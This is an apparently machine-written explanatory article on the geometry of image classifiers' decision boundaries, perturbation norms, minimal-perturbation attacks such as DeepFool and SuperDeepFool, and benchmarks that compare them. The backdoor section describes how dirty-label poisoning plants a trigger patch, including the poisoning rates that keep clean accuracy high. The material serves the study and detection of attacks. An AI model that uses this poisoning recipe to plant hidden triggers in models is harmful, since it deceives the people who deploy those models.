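# Decision-boundary geometry and the energy needed to fool neural classifiers

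## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the size of a perturbation

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, most often an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. This divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one per class, and the surfaces where these regions meet are the classifier's decision boundaries. A person can fool the classifier by altering a correctly classified input until it crosses one of these boundaries. The size of the alteration, which researchers often call its energy, measures how hard the classifier is to fool.

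Researchers measure the energy needed to fool a network to judge how well it withstands tampering with its inputs. They also use it to look for backdoors, which are malicious behaviours that whoever trains a network can hide in it. If a network with a backdoor is easier to fool than one without, this measurement could expose the backdoor.

### Scores and boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually scale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1.

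The network uses these numbers to compute one score per class, called a logit. We write f_i(x) for the score of class i on input x. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Most networks also pass the logits through a function called softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these results as class probabilities and take the class with the largest as the label. For example, logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the logits alone determine the prediction.

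Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs for which f_i(x) = f_j(x). This is one equation in 3,072 unknowns, and its solutions generally form a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The decision boundary proper is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. If cat and dog tie at 2 while ship scores 5, the network outputs ship, and a small step that breaks the tie does not change the output.

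If every score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, each boundary would be flat, like a straight line on a page but in many dimensions. The layers of a neural network are not linear, so its boundaries can bend. Papers often show them as curves between coloured areas on a plane, but these drawings can make a distant boundary look close. Paiton and colleagues warn that the usual method, which projects the whole space down to two dimensions, can put distant points on the same spot and distort the distances between the rest.

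### Perturbations

A perturbation is a vector δ added to an input x to change the classifier's output. For images, every value of x + δ must lie between 0 and 1, because no pixel can be darker than black (0) or brighter than white (1). If i is the correct class, the perturbation succeeds when some other class has a higher score than i, that is, when the largest f_j(x + δ) over all j other than i exceeds f_i(x + δ).

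Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that small changes to an image can change the class a neural network assigns to it. In their most extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This is a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, too small for anyone to see.

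An untargeted perturbation only has to move an input into any wrong class. A targeted perturbation has to produce a class the attacker chose beforehand, such as "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign. A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the predicted class of a large share of all inputs, so the attacker can compute it once and add it to images taken later.

### Four norms, and several meanings of "energy"

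To call one perturbation smaller than another, one needs a rule that turns a vector into a single number. The usual rules are the Lp norms, which Carlini and Wagner write as

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. With p = 2 it is the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. As p grows, the largest change outweighs all the others, and in the limit the formula gives the L∞ norm, which is the biggest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner describe L∞ as a budget that lets an attacker change any number of pixels, each by up to some limit. The L0 "norm" counts the values that differ. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the count.

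Published figures can be hard to compare because papers differ in how they count changes and scale brightness. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once, while other authors count it three times. They also measure brightness from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 255 used in image files, the same perturbation has L1, L2 and L∞ norms 255 times as large. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms matches human eyesight exactly, and they decline to say which is best.

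In work on fooling classifiers, "energy" means a norm of the perturbation δ. *Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020), a method for detecting networks with backdoors, defines it as the L1 norm, E = ‖δ‖₁. The method generates perturbations under an L∞ or L2 limit but measures their energy in L1.

"Energy" has other meanings in related fields. In signal processing, it usually means the sum of a signal's squared values, which is the *squared* L2 norm, so a reader who uses that definition will get different numbers and sometimes a different ranking. The energy in energy-based models is unrelated. These machine-learning models use a formula from statistical physics to assign a number called energy to each possible input, rather than to a change in the input. "Energy-latency" attacks, which *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology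 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists among threats to a system's availability, are also unrelated, because they concern the energy that hardware consumes.

### Faint noise against a small patch

Two changes to a CIFAR-10 image show how much the choice of norm matters. The first shifts each of the image's 3,072 values up or down by 8/255, which adds faint noise to the whole picture. The second changes only a square of 3 by 3 pixels, shifting each of its 27 values (3 × 3 pixels × 3 color channels) by the full range, from 0 to 1.

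Both cases come from practice. RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their resistance to perturbations, most commonly reports results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this limit allows unrealistically large perturbations, since even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the perturbed images. The patch, a 3-by-3 square at full brightness in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 image, is the trigger in a code example that accompanies *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for research on backdoors.

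| Measure | Noise of 8/255 on every value | 3×3 patch, full range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 (values changed) | 3,072 | 27 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 27 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 5.20 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| Squared L2 | 3.02 | 27 |

The noise has an L1 norm of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4, and an L2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The patch changes 27 values by 1 each, so its L1 norm is 27 and its L2 norm is √27, or about 5.2.

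The patch is a much smaller perturbation than the noise by L0 or L1, but three times as large by L2 and about 32 times as large by L∞. In the signal-processing sense, energy is the squared L2 norm, so the patch has nine times the energy of the noise, whereas by Zhang and colleagues' definition it has little more than a quarter of the noise's energy. The measures differ because L2 and L∞ weight large changes to single values heavily, while L1 counts one change of 1 the same as a hundred changes of 0.01.

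The noise is larger than the patch under L1 but smaller under L2 at any strength between about 2.2/255, where their L1 norms are equal, and about 23.9/255, where their L2 norms are equal. The comparison also depends on image size. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, noise of 8/255 has an L1 norm of about 4,722 and an L2 norm of about 12.2, while the patch still measures 27 and 5.20, so the noise is larger under both norms. An energy figure therefore means little without the norm and the image size, and changing the norm can reverse which of two networks ranks as easier to fool. Later arguments about backdoors depend on this, because triggers are often small patches.

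The figures in the patch column are upper limits for a white square. On a black corner, the square changes all 27 values by 1. On a mid-grey corner it changes them by 0.5, which halves the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, and on a white corner it changes nothing.

### Backdoors

The perturbations described so far act on a finished network, but an attacker plants a backdoor earlier. The backdoor makes the model output the attacker's chosen class, called the target class, whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Some authors call models with a backdoor Trojaned. Models without a backdoor and inputs without a trigger are called clean.

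The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Suppose the trigger is a small white square and the target class is "ship". The attacker stamps the square on a share of the training images and changes their labels to "ship", whatever they show. Training then proceeds as normal on all the images, with no special algorithm. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, which pushes the network to give clean images their true class and stamped images the class "ship". The association is easy to learn because the square always comes with the same label, while the look of a cat or a dog varies from photograph to photograph.

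*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, defines the poisoning rate as the share of the data that is altered. It calls the method dirty-label poisoning when the labels are false. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, which makes the tampering harder to spot when someone inspects the data. Attackers can also insert malicious code or alter a model's weights directly, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. The result is measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor, and by clean accuracy, which is the share of clean inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

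*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought the danger of backdoored networks to attention. It considers a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the result only if it reaches a certain accuracy on images the firm has never had. The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a standard network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In one version of the attack, the backdoored network was trained to read each marked digit as the next one up. It did so for more than 99% of marked digits. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network, so an accuracy test on clean digits would not have revealed the backdoor.

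Gu and colleagues then used photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

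With the bomb trigger, average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

An attacker has to take some care to keep clean accuracy high. For *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) trained 3,460 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. They found that a poisoning rate of 50% hurt performance on clean images, while a rate below 10% could make the trigger unreliable, so they settled on 15% to 20%. They also treated a backdoored model as invalid if its clean accuracy was not close to a clean model's, giving a gap of 2% as an example. This selection partly explains why the backdoored models in their collection match the clean ones so closely, though a real attacker would have good reason to select in the same way. Researchers still use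 almost the same recipe. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a white 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner, changes the labels of poisoned images to class 0, and tests poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

Such a square is a perturbation with an L1 norm of at most 27 on a colour image, and it makes a backdoored model assign almost any input to one class. Zhang and colleagues therefore hypothesise that backdoored models take less energy to fool than clean ones, even for someone who does not know the trigger.

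Defenders alter training data too. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on perturbed inputs with their true labels so that it learns to classify them correctly. Paiton and colleagues describe this method as widely considered the best available defence against adversarial attacks.

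## Distance from one input to the boundary

An input's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that takes it there, called the minimal perturbation. For a linear model, a simple formula gives this distance. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network of practical size, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network. Their estimates can be several times too large.

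### The minimal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the distance as the solution of an optimisation problem:

Δ(x) = min ‖δ‖₂ over all δ for which k̂(x + δ) ≠ k̂(x).

Here k̂(x) is the class the network predicts for x, and Δ(x) is the L2 length of the shortest perturbation that changes this prediction. Any other Lp norm can replace L2. The prediction changes only just beyond the boundary, so strictly speaking Δ(x) is a limit that the lengths of successful perturbations approach.

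For images, the limits on pixel values rule out some perturbations, so they can lengthen the distance but never shorten it.

Some papers, including *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which is about measuring robustness with several attacks together, instead require the prediction to differ from the input's correct class. This definition agrees with the earlier one on every input that the network classifies correctly. On a misclassified input, the distance is zero by this definition and usually positive by the earlier one, which affects any average over a test set.

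Gradient descent cannot handle this problem directly, because the condition "the class changes" either holds or fails and has no slope to follow. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) call an exact solution intractable in general, because the classifier is non-convex and the input space is high-dimensional.

### Linear models and dual norms

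A model with two classes can use a single function f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input value. The model predicts the first class where f is positive and the second where f is negative, so the boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. We can think of f as the first class's score minus the second's.

Adding δ to the input changes f by w·δ, so δ reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has an L2 norm of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. The perturbation δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂² has exactly this norm and does reach the boundary, so the L2 distance is

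|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

For other norms, Hölder's inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, where q is the dual of p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The distance in the Lp norm is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. The dual of 2 is 2, and 1 and ∞ are duals of each other. An L∞ limit allows every input value to change at once, so the distance depends on the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. An L1 limit caps the total change, which has the most effect when it is all applied to the input value with the largest absolute weight, so the distance depends on ‖w‖∞.

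If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is x = (3, 4), then f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance | Minimal perturbation | Point reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 4 (largest weight) | 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |
| L2 | 5 | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| L∞ | 7 (sum of weights) | 2.86 | (−2.86, −2.86) | (0.14, 1.14) |

All three end points lie on the boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, but they differ because the nearest boundary point depends on the norm.

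The L1 solution lowers the second value to −1, which no pixel can have. If values may not fall below 0, the smallest L1 change lowers the second value by 4, which reduces f to 4, and then lowers the first by 4/3. The L1 distance rises from 5 to about 5.33.

The same formulas explain why tiny changes to each input value can fool a model with thousands of inputs. Suppose a linear model for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each 1 or −1, and f(x) = 10. The L1 distance is 10 and the L2 distance is about 0.18, but the L∞ distance is only 10/3,072, or about 0.0033. This is less than one step on the scale of 256 brightness levels.

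With more than two classes, each class k other than the predicted class k̂ has its own flat boundary with k̂. The L2 distance from the input to that boundary is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by ‖w_k − w_k̂‖₂, the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the decision boundary. The class with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose cat scores 10, dog 8 and ship 4, and the difference from cat's weights has length 1 for dog and 6 for ship. The boundary with dog is then (10 − 8)/1 = 2 away, and the boundary with ship is (10 − 4)/6 = 1 away.

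### Distance and the logit margin

The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits. It takes one pass through the network to compute, but its size depends on the scale of the logits, so it is not a reliable measure of safety on its own.

In the worked example, the logit margin is 20 and ‖w‖₂ is 5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. Multiplying all logits by ten raises the margin to 200. The weights also grow tenfold, which raises ‖w‖₂ to 50, and the distance is still 200/50 = 4. The boundary stays where it was because no prediction changes.

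Softmax probabilities are also a poor guide to distance. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and −1 by ten raises the first class's probability from about 0.705 to 0.99995 but doesn't change the image's distance to the boundary. Converting a margin into a distance requires dividing it by how fast it changes as the input moves. For a linear model, this rate is ‖w‖₂ everywhere. In a neural network, the rate varies from place to place, so the division gives only an approximation.

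Papers use the word "margin" for two different quantities, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the distance in input space.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula to a network over and over. It works like this:

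1. At the current point, compute every class's score and the gradient of that score with respect to the input. The gradients play the part of the weights, so together they describe a linear model that matches the network near this point.
2. For each rival class, divide the gap between its score and that of the original class by the length of the difference between their gradients. This is the rival's distance in the linear model. Pick the class with the smallest distance.
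3. Step straight to that class's boundary in the linear model.
4. Run the network at the new point. If it still predicts the original class, go back to the first step from there. Otherwise stop and add up all the steps.

The process often ends almost exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm lengthens the total perturbation slightly to cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set this increase at 2%. For other Lp norms, the second step divides by the dual norm of the gradient difference, and the shape of the step changes to match. Multiplying all logits by ten does not affect any step, because the gaps and the gradients grow by the same factor.

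DeepFool is fast, usually needing fewer than three iterations in the 2015 tests. On a laptop, it took 110 milliseconds to fool a small network on one MNIST digit, while the earlier optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds. DeepFool's perturbations were also slightly smaller.

### Why DeepFool can miss the nearest point

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and may not converge to the minimal perturbation. Each step is the shortest one for the linear model at that point, but that model doesn't match the boundary further away, and no later step corrects the direction of the first.

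In the following example, DeepFool's perturbation is more than twice as long as the distance to the boundary. The input has two values, u and v, and the classifier is f = v − u², so the boundary is the parabola v = u². At the input (0.1, 4.25), f is 4.24 and its gradient is (−0.2, 1), so the linear model puts the boundary far below. DeepFool steps to about (0.92, 0.17), where f is negative, and stops after one round with a perturbation of length 4.16 (before the extra 2%). But the parabola also rises on both sides of the input, and its nearest point, at about (1.94, 3.78), is only 1.90 away.

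The step is too long for two reasons. It overshoots the boundary, and stopping it at the boundary would reduce its length to 3.65. The rest of the excess arises because the step goes down instead of sideways.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found both errors in real networks. A minimal L2 perturbation has to end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. They shrank DeepFool's perturbations for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, and the share of fooled images dropped sharply only at about 90% of full length. Any shrinking would have undone perturbations that ended on the boundary. They also measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which would ideally be 1. The average was 0.89 for a small, simple network and 0.14 for ResNet-18, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees.

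SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until the class changes. It then computes the gradient at the point reached, which indicates the direction perpendicular to the boundary there, and shortens the perturbation by projecting it onto this gradient. If the shorter perturbation no longer fools the network, SuperDeepFool repeats the process from the new point.

In the parabola example, one round of this correction reduces the perturbation from 4.16 to 2.67, and shortening it to the boundary gives 1.96, close to the true 1.90. But the correction fails if the input is moved to (0, 4.25). DeepFool then steps straight down to (0, 0) and meets the parabola at a right angle, so the projection changes nothing and the perturbation stays at 4.25, although the true distance is 2. Meeting the boundary at a right angle is necessary for a minimal perturbation but not sufficient.

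Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared several ways of combining DeepFool steps with projections on CIFAR-10. Plain DeepFool's perturbations had a median L2 norm of 0.15 and took 14 gradient computations per image. Alternating single steps with single projections reduced the median to 0.13, and running DeepFool to the end before each projection reduced it to 0.10 with 32 gradient computations. For ResNet-18, the average cosine between the perturbation and the boundary's normal rose from 0.14 to 0.72, which is still about 44 degrees from the normal.

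They then compared this last version with other attacks that look for small perturbations. The table gives the median L2 norm for a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
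| DDN | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

SuperDeepFool needed between 25 and 49 gradient computations per image on these networks, while every other method except DeepFool needed 100 or more. However, ALMA did better on a hardened network for MNIST digits, where its median was 1.26, compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool and 5.31 for DeepFool. ALMA used about twenty times as many gradient computations as SuperDeepFool there.

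DeepFool's error also varies between networks, which matters more than its size when comparing models. Adversarial training moved the ImageNet network's boundary 4.4 times further away by DeepFool's estimates, but almost nine times further by SuperDeepFool's. Overestimating every distance by the same factor would not change this ratio, but DeepFool overestimated by a factor of about 3.4 for the standard network and 1.7 for the adversarially trained one.

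### Upper and lower bounds

An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.3 proves that the boundary is at most 0.3 away, but the boundary could be closer. Every successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the distance, as *Adversarial Frontiers* points out for all minimum-norm attacks. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better one might have succeeded. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples only as upper bounds, and notes that finding better examples takes more computing time.

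A lower bound on the distance requires a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the class. One way to prove this is to limit how fast the score can fall. In the parabola example, every point within 1.36 of the input has u between −1.46 and 1.46, so the gradient of f has length at most about 3.09 there. Over a distance of 1.36, f can fall by at most 1.36 × 3.09, or about 4.20. It starts at 4.24, so it stays positive and the class cannot change. The distance to the boundary therefore lies between 1.36 and the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack has found. The true distance, 1.90, is in that range.

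Verification methods construct such proofs for neural networks, either layer by layer or by searching through cases. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described these methods as requiring a lot of computation and usually limited to certain types of classifier. If a verifier has to use loose estimates to finish in reasonable time, its lower bound is still valid but may be far below the true distance.

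Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p above one half, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This bound is exact for a linear model. The input in the first worked example lies 4 from the boundary. With σ = 4, the noise leaves its class unchanged with probability Φ(4/4) ≈ 0.841, so the bound is 4 × Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 4, which matches the true distance.

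The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. The original network's boundary may be closer to the input. Because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the bound holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Upper and lower bounds enclose the true distance only if both refer to the same classifier, input and norm.

### How far current attacks disagree

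Researchers who propose a new attack usually report that it beats the older ones, and they choose the test conditions themselves. To compare attacks on equal terms, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

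Some of these attacks look for the smallest perturbation directly. Others maximise the error within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. For these, the researchers searched for the smallest limit at which the attack worked. They doubled the limit after each failure or halved it after each success until they had one limit that failed and one that worked, then narrowed the gap between them.

Nobody knows the true distances, so Cinà and colleagues recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack had found for each image and scored every attack against these records. An attack that matches the record on every image scores 100%. The score is the total amount by which an attack's perturbations fall below the largest record, counting zero for any that don't, divided by the same total for the records themselves. Suppose the records for three images are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They fall below 1.5 by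 1, 0.5 and 0, which adds up to 1.5. An attack that needs perturbations of 1, 2 and 3 falls below 1.5 only on the first image, by 0.5, so it scores 0.5/1.5, or 33%, although its perturbations are only twice as large as the records.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 98.4% in L0, 93.2% in L1, 92.9% in L2 and 97.6% in L∞. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that some other attack found. The worst implementations scored 25.6% in L1, 22.6% in L2 and 32% in L∞. DeepFool was among the worst in L2, scoring 40.6% in one library and 32.3% in another.

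DeepFool's average combines very different scores on different networks. In the first of these libraries, it scored 67.2% on the undefended network, 50% on one with adversarial training and 0.9% on one whose defence works by obscuring its gradients. DeepFool did badly on the last network because it relies on local gradients. The boundary was still within reach, since APGD, another gradient attack, scored 95.8% on the same network. Testing that network with DeepFool alone would have made it seem far more robust than it was.

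Different implementations of the same attack also gave different results. On CIFAR-10 in L1, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's default settings restart the attack five times from random points, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller limits. On ImageNet in L2, the original version was weaker, scoring 36.2% against 95.9% for another library's version, and the two versions maximised different measures of error. The scores therefore apply to attacks run with their default settings and at most 2,000 passes, and other settings could change the ranking.

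Members of the AttackBench team also developed σ-zero and DDN, the attacks that came first in L0 and L2 respectively, so the comparison is not entirely independent. It is public, however, and anyone can repeat it. The combined record is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so an attack can score near 100% even if every attack misses the nearest part of the boundary.

One response is to run several attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. This is still an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so adding an attack can take more time but never makes the estimate worse. *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for this purpose. Some runs may be targeted at a particular wrong class to guide the search, but any misclassification counts.

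### Average robustness

To describe a whole model with one number, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the size of each input's perturbation by the size of the input itself and take the mean over a test set of N inputs:

ρ = (1/N) Σ ‖δ(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

Average robustness is the mean, over a set of images, of each image's distance to the boundary divided by the image's norm. The division removes the units, so a brightness scale from 0 to 255 gives the same result as one from 0 to 1. It also makes the result depend on how bright the images are. If two images with norms of 10 and 40 both lie 0.1 from the boundary, the darker one counts as 0.01 and the brighter one as 0.0025. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the plain mean distance instead, so figures from the two definitions cannot be compared directly.

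In practice, researchers use an attack to estimate the minimal perturbations in the formula. With DeepFool, two networks trained on ImageNet, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, had average robustness of 0.0027 and 0.0019, respectively. A perturbation about one five-hundredth the size of the image was typically enough to fool GoogLeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured both networks with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They used the smallest shift that fooled each network on 90% of the images. This gave 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet, which are 13 and 25 times the DeepFool estimates and make GoogLeNet appear the more robust of the two. The estimates are higher partly because every image receives the same shift, even when a much smaller one would have been enough.

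Even with exact distances, a mean can hide vulnerable inputs. Suppose model A has ten test images, each with a relative distance of 0.02, while model B has nine at 0.002 and one at 0.182. Both models have a mean of 0.02, but an attacker who can change an image by 0.5% of its norm fools model A on none of the ten images and model B on nine. The medians differ, at 0.02 for A and 0.002 for B, but a median can still be high when four images out of ten lie almost on the boundary.

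A curve showing the share of inputs still classified correctly at each perturbation size keeps this information, and AttackBench uses such curves. If the curve extends until that share reaches zero, the area under it equals the mean distance, with inputs that are misclassified from the start counted as zero. Models A and B would have curves with the same area but very different shapes.

Mickisch and colleagues tracked the mean distance to the boundary while training networks on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. After each pass through the training data, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The mean distance rose sharply after the first pass and then fell, even late in training, when error rates were already low. It stayed much higher with adversarial training. Since DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance, and its accuracy differs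 between networks, some of the change may reflect how well the attack worked at each stage.

They also found that misclassified images were, on average, significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. An average over a whole test set mixes these two groups, so two models with different error rates can differ in mean distance even if their correctly classified images are equally far from the boundary.

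## The curvature of the boundary and the cost of random noise

The distance from an input to the boundary describes the worst case, in which an attacker knows the best direction and moves the input straight along it. Random noise has to be much larger, typically about √d times this distance if the boundary is flat, where d is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is about 55 times. How well the rule holds for a real network depends on how much its boundary bends.

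### Random noise against a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance r from the input. Let n be the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary, and let v be a random unit vector. Noise of length t along v moves the input a distance t(v·n) towards the boundary, so the input reaches it when t = r/(v·n). If v·n is negative, v leads away from the boundary and −v leads towards it. If we allow both directions, the noise needs a length of r/|v·n|.

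The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1. Because v is a random direction, the squares all have the same average, 1/d. The average of (v·n)² is also 1/d, because we can rotate the axes so that n lies along one of them. |v·n| is therefore typically about 1/√d, so the noise must have a length of about √d × r. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388.

The distance to the boundary varies widely between random directions. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is more than 82 times the minimal distance in half of them. It is less than 28 times the minimal distance in one direction out of twenty, and more than 880 times in another one out of twenty, which runs almost parallel to the boundary. The mean over all directions is infinite, so only a median or a typical value is meaningful.

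The factor of 55 can determine whether a person sees the perturbation. SuperDeepFool fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations whose median L2 norm was 0.09. A perturbation of that size changes a typical pixel value by less than half a step on the scale of 256 brightness levels. Random noise 55 times as large has a norm of about 5 and changes a typical pixel value by about 23 steps, which is visible as grain.

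### Random subspaces

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses the term semi-random noise for the case where an attacker can choose the direction of a perturbation, but only within a random subspace. The subspace has m dimensions and is spanned by m random directions. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation inside it that changes the class.

Against a flat boundary, the best direction in the subspace is the one closest to n. The part of n that lies in the subspace has a squared length of m/d on average, so the perturbation needs a length of about

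√(d/m) × r.

With m = 1 this is the √d law for random noise, and with m = d it is the minimal distance. Because of the square root, even a small subspace helps the attacker considerably. On a CIFAR-10 image, a subspace spanned by about 31 random patterns, or 1% of the dimensions, reduces the perturbation needed from 55 times the minimal distance to 10 times.

For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the size of the noise needed to change the classifier's decision is close to this formula with high probability. With a single boundary and at least 250 dimensions in the subspace, it is within about 13% of the formula with 90% probability. For one random direction, the same guarantee only bounds it between 0.31 and 33 times √d × r.

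They then tested the formula on neural networks, using 1,000 images per network and a search similar to DeepFool's. The table gives the average size of the noise needed to fool LeNet, a small early network, and VGG-19, a much larger one, as a multiple of the minimal distance.

| Share of dimensions (m/d) | Predicted | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
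| 1/16 | 4 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.24 | 6.12 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.48 | 8.24 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.4 |

The attacker's patterns need not look like noise. In one demonstration, the subspace consisted of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had one dimension for every 228 in the image, so the formula predicts a perturbation about 15 times as large as the minimal distance. A faint combination of these words made a network classify a photograph as a pineapple, although the altered picture looked the same as the original. The example goes slightly beyond the theory because these patterns are not random directions.

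### How flat the boundary has to be

The formula can fail for a curved boundary because random noise moves the input far sideways. A boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its flat approximation by about s²/(2R) at a sideways distance s. Semi-random noise moves the input about √(d/m) × r sideways before it reaches the boundary, so the departure there is about (d/m)r²/(2R). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/m)r/2.

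Fawzi and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side. They do this on both sides, take the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary, and define the curvature κ as 1 divided by that radius. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. The condition is

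κ × r ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where r is the distance to that boundary. The constant ζ is below 1.3 for subspaces of at least 250 dimensions but far larger for a single direction. If the condition holds for every rival class near enough to matter, the cost lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) × r, with some further allowance for chance.

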